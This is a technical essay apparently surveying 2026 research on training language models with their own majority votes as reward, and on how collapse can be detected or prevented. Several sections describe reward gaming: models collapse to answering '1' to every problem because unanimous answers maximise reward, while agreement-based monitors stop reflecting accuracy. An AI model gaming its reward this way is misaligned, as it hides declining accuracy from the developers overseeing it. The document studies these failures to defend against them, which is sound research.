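Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question are the same wrong answer, and the other 40% are right. In a majority vote among 32 samples, the wrong answer will win about 87% of the time. In a typical group, 19 samples are wrong and 13 are right. Shafayat and colleagues' algorithm subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of the other 31. Each wrong answer matches the majority, so it scores 1 − 18/31 = 0.42, while each right answer scores 0 − 19/31 = −0.61. The update makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer, which is then more likely to win the next vote.

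Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a formula for the average speed of this process with two possible answers and three samples per vote. If a share $p$ of samples gives one of the answers, each update changes its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by an average amount proportional to

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This shrinks toward zero as $p$ approaches 1, but it is positive whenever $p$ is above one half, so the majority answer keeps gaining. The table follows the example, and its unit of time is the time it takes to get from 60% to 80%.

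| Training time | Samples giving the wrong answer | Accuracy | Chance that two samples disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 32% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 9.8 | 99% | 1% | 2% |

A developer who used disagreement to estimate the error rate, as Jiang and colleagues did with neural networks, would see the estimate fall from 48% to 2% while the true error rate rose from 60% to 99%.

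The same process helps when the majority is right. Suppose the model's answers split 60 to 40 on each of 100 questions, and the leading answer is right on 60 of the questions and the other answer on the remaining 40. The model is then calibrated. Its average accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, and its disagreement of 48% equals its error rate. Training makes the model give the leading answer every time, which raises accuracy to 60%. Disagreement falls to zero, so as an estimate of the error rate, which is now 40%, it is 40 percentage points too low.

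He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a proof that training drives the probability of the initial majority answer to 1, assuming that the majority answer never changes. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that training corrects a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyze a simplified model of a single question with a similar reward, without making this assumption. They derive that almost every starting point leads to the answer that was most common at first, unless something encourages varied answers strongly enough.

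In experiments on single questions, training usually didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was correct. He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using the model's confidence in its own answer as the reward instead of a majority vote. On 22 problems, the preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong. Training corrected the answer to two of the other three problems and made the answer to the third wrong.

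### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on three collections of problems. They tested it on other competition problems and compared it with a copy trained on true answers.

| Training problems | Number | Result of training on majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | About as good as training on true answers, but collapsed when training went beyond two passes |
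| AIME competition, 1983–2023 | 919 | About as good as training on true answers |
| DAPO, harder competition problems | 17,398 | Peaked after 400 to 600 updates at 75% of the final accuracy with true answers, then collapsed |

Peak accuracy was about twice that of the original model on all three collections. Each update used 16 problems, so the DAPO run peaked after the model had trained on roughly 40% to 55% of the collection. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every problem with "1", surrounded by incoherent text. Its average reward had jumped, because samples that all answer "1" always agree. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

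He and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Accuracy at first matched that of training on true answers, then fell while the reward kept rising. They tried many settings, but training collapsed after about 1,000 updates even with the most stable combination.

The single-question calculation cannot explain this, because nothing in it pushes different questions toward the same answer. In the example with 100 questions, accuracy rises to 60% and stays there. Ding attributes the effect to the model parameters that questions share. Training on every question pushes a parameter that makes "1" more likely everywhere, while anything specific to one question is changed only by that question's share of the training. With more questions, each one settles more slowly, so a shared bias has more time to grow.

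In Ding's model, half the questions initially favor each of two answers, all with the same confidence. Collapse to a single answer occurs when the number of questions exceeds about

$$N_c = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^*/F)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared influence, $\delta$ is the size of the random bias that starts the process, $F$ is the initial value from the formula above, and $F^* = 0.096$ is its maximum. If $\lambda$ is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.01, the limit is about 170 questions when answers split 60 to 40, and about 850 when they split 70 to 30. Above a split of 79 to 21, a small common bias dies out however many questions there are.

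This fits two observations. He et al. found that training was stable with 128 or fewer problems but not with 512 or more. Shafayat et al. avoided collapse on DAPO for three full passes by training only on the third of problems where the original model's votes agreed most. Selecting problems this way needs no labels, and the trained model did about as well as one trained on true answers to all of DAPO.

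Ding also tested the theory on a small neural network. Removing the shared influence prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. However, predictions made from the network's state at the start of training were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. The shared influence may be the cause, but developers can't yet use the theory to decide how many questions are safe.

### Pseudo-labels from a fixed checkpoint

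Shafayat and colleagues took the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer to each training problem and trained the model on these fixed answers. Training was much more stable than when the majority answers were recomputed as the model changed, and accuracy was about as high.

This is probably because a model can no longer raise its reward by changing the labels. If it starts answering "1" to everything, it earns a reward only on problems whose stored label is 1. But the fixed labels are no more accurate than the original votes. In the example with a 60% wrong majority, the stored label is most likely wrong, and training still teaches the model to repeat it.

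Fixed labels also make monitoring easier. Their accuracy doesn't change, so developers could measure it once on a labeled sample. A sudden drop in how often the model matches the labels would reveal a collapse to one answer. A gradual drop would be harder to interpret, because the model might be correcting wrong labels. Shafayat and colleagues did not test this way of detecting collapse.

### When agreement is only measured

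Agreement among a model's answers can be a poor guide to accuracy even if no model is trained on it. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers to each of the 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of the vote among 64 answers | 36.9% | 31.3% |
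| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy of the vote where agreement was highest | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions because the most common answer was wrong. It still raised average accuracy slightly, because a question that the model answers correctly 20% of the time can lose at most 20 points, while one whose most common answer is correct can gain much more. Training on votes gradually produces the same effect as voting, so these models would probably have similar losses on individual questions if they trained on their own votes.

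The last row matters most for estimating accuracy. When Llama's answers agreed most, the majority vote was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than when they agreed least. Bahuguna has no explanation for this. The model was close to guessing on these questions, so its answers may have agreed because of biases unrelated to the correct answer.

Agreement was much more informative in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), which tested models that read charts. A program drew the same data in eight styles, varying features such as colors, fonts and plotting software. The correct answer to a question about the data was the same for all eight charts, so any disagreement between a model's answers came from the model. Agreement was the share of the eight answers that matched the most common one.

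Khanbayov and Kurban used the AUROC to measure how well agreement predicts correctness. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question whose majority answer is correct has higher agreement than a randomly chosen question whose majority answer is wrong, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. It ranged from 0.858 to 0.907 across the three models they tested.

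Voting across several drawings of the same chart was also more accurate than voting across repeated answers about one drawing. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vote across eight drawings was right on 70.1% of questions, compared with 64.4% for a vote among eight answers about one drawing, which was no more accurate than a single answer.

Khanbayov and Kurban also work out when agreement guarantees a right answer. If the most common wrong answer never makes up more than $1/L$ of the wrong answers, agreement above $1/L$ means that the majority is right. In the example where every wrong sample gives the same answer, $L$ is 1, so even full agreement guarantees nothing. For questions with a wrong majority, they estimated a median $L$ of 1.33 to 1.50, or thresholds of 67% to 75%. But half of those questions had a lower $L$, so agreement above these thresholds doesn't guarantee a right answer. Developers also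 need true answers to estimate $L$.

### When training rewards agreement

Khanbayov and Kurban then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers across the eight drawings. They used 250 questions about five types of chart and held out 100 questions about two other types. The table shows the range of changes over five runs.

| Change after training | Chart types used in training | Held-out chart types |
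|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the vote across eight drawings | −3.6 to −21.2 points | −10.4 to −27.2 points |
| Accuracy on a single drawing | +1.0 to −11.4 points | −8.4 to −18.8 points |
| AUROC of agreement | −0.014 to −0.124 | +0.009 to +0.100 |

On the held-out charts, accuracy fell in every run while agreement became better at predicting which answers were right, as measured by AUROC. AUROC depends only on how agreement ranks the questions, so it would stay the same if agreement rose equally on all of them, and it could rise even if agreement fell. The rise in AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model became "more confidently self-consistent" on charts it now answered worse, which is how Khanbayov and Kurban read it. They state in a figure caption that agreement itself rose in every run, but their table of the five runs lists only accuracy and AUROC.

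The held-out result still shows that agreement can rank answers well while a model's overall accuracy is falling, so a developer who relied on the ranking alone would miss the decline.

On the chart types used in training, AUROC fell in all five runs. This fits Khanbayov and Kurban's broader argument that rewarding agreement makes agreement less informative. The evidence comes from one model and one training method. Khanbayov and Kurban note that Kaya and colleagues found gains from similar training on nine other benchmarks, so such training does not always reduce accuracy.

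Because measuring agreement doesn't change the model, developers can check on a labeled sample how often answers with, for example, 80% agreement are right, and then use that figure for similar questions. Once training rewards agreement, the figure is no longer reliable. In the example with 100 questions, the 60 right answers and the 40 wrong ones all eventually reach 100% agreement.

### Watching for right answers to disappear

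*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) follows individual problems during TTRL. On problems the model ended up getting wrong, the right answer often won some early votes and then disappeared. The paper proposes using the flip rate, which is how often the winning answer changes from one training step to the next, as a warning. In the paper's runs, the flip rate rose while answers were competing and dropped when one answer took over, before accuracy visibly fell.

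Their method, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate in three ways:

- It reduces the reward on problems whose winning answer keeps changing.
- It gives a small reward to losing answers that receive at least a quarter of the votes, while the flip rate is high.
- It skips some updates on problems where answers once competed and one now dominates.

The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

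| Model | Before training | TTRL | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

The improvements over TTRL are useful, but how much damage TTRL had done is less clear. For the Llama model, Lin and colleagues classify 53.8% of MATH-500 problems as degraded by TTRL and only 0.2% as learned. Accuracy on degraded problems fell by an average of 63 points, and no group except the learned problems improved. Average accuracy should therefore have dropped by more than 30 points, yet they report a rise from 43.9% to 52.1%. They argue that gains on problems the model could already solve hide the damage, but their figures show no such gains. The two measurements must differ in some way that Lin and colleagues don't explain.

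TTRL-Guard uses only the model's votes over time, so it can't distinguish a right answer taking over from a wrong one. With 64 samples per vote, a question that splits 60 to 40 has a flip rate that starts at about 10% and falls in the same way whether the leading answer is right or wrong. This is the flip symmetry again, within a single question. Lin and colleagues report that the method works best when initial accuracy is between 30% and 70%, and that its settings may need tuning for each dataset. Developers would need some true answers to check whether accuracy is in that range or whether the settings need tuning.

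Hwang and Hwang tried to keep right answers in the vote by adding a bonus for rare answers. On MATH-500, the bonus prevented collapse and increased the chance that at least one of 32 samples was right, but it lowered the accuracy of single answers compared with ordinary TTRL. They prove, in their simplified model, that encouraging all answers equally leaves the answers' order unchanged. Equal encouragement can therefore keep a right answer available, but it does not correct a wrong majority, so choosing the right answer still requires other evidence.

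### Checking votes with outside evidence

For some questions, a computer program can supply that evidence. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a second language model turn the reasoning behind each sampled answer into a short Python program. A code interpreter runs the program, and the answer is confirmed if it matches the result. Each confirmed answer then counts as $\omega$ votes instead of one.

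Suppose 60 of 100 samples give the same wrong answer and the other 40 give the right one. If the check confirms 20 of the right samples and 5 of the wrong ones, and each confirmed sample counts as $\omega = 4$ votes, the right answer gets 20 + 20 × 4 = 100 votes and the wrong one gets 55 + 5 × 4 = 75. The pseudo-label is then correct, so training rewards the right answer. Whatever the value of $\omega$, the vote reverses only if the check confirms more right samples than wrong ones.

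With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the method reached 20.8% accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 15.8% for ordinary TTRL. The gain on MATH-500 was smaller, from 73.0% to 74.6%, and within the variation between runs. Averaged over three benchmarks, the gains for five models ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 points.

The interpreter does arithmetic reliably however much training changes the first model. But the second language model writes the program, and if it misreads a problem in the same way as the first, the program will confirm the wrong answer. The method also requires questions that a program can check, so it suits calculations and logic puzzles better than judging whether an essay is persuasive.

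People can also supply evidence by labeling some of the questions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies which questions are worth labeling during this kind of training. An "oracle" strategy that tended to pick questions with wrong pseudo-labels substantially reduced collapse, but it is difficult for developers to find those questions without already knowing the answers.

### Using these signals as an alarm

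Lin et al. and Liao et al. measured whether their methods improve training, but neither group tested its signal as a drift alarm with a known false-alarm rate. Such a test of the flip rate would have to include training runs in which accuracy kept rising, because the flip rate also falls when the model settles on right answers.

Other signals have the same problem. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, the average reward jumped as accuracy collapsed, but when they trained on only the easiest third of the problems, the reward quickly rose to about 0.9 without any collapse. An alarm set at 0.85 would have gone off falsely on the easy problems. A model's answers also become less varied when it trains on true answers, although He and colleagues found that this happens faster when it trains on votes.

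A developer could instead count how often the model gives the same answer to different questions. This would detect a model that answers "1" to everything, but not one that settles on a different wrong answer to each question. Training the model to avoid repeating answers can also hide the problem. Ding added a reward for a varied overall mix of answers, which stopped the small network from giving one answer to everything, but the network then collapsed in another way and its accuracy still fell.

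Shafayat and colleagues showed that a few true answers can be enough to decide when to stop training. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and kept the version of the model that did best on them. That version's accuracy on the other test sets was also close to the best the model reached during training. If the model answers each held-out problem once, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 3.8 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse, but detecting a decline of two or three points would require more labels.
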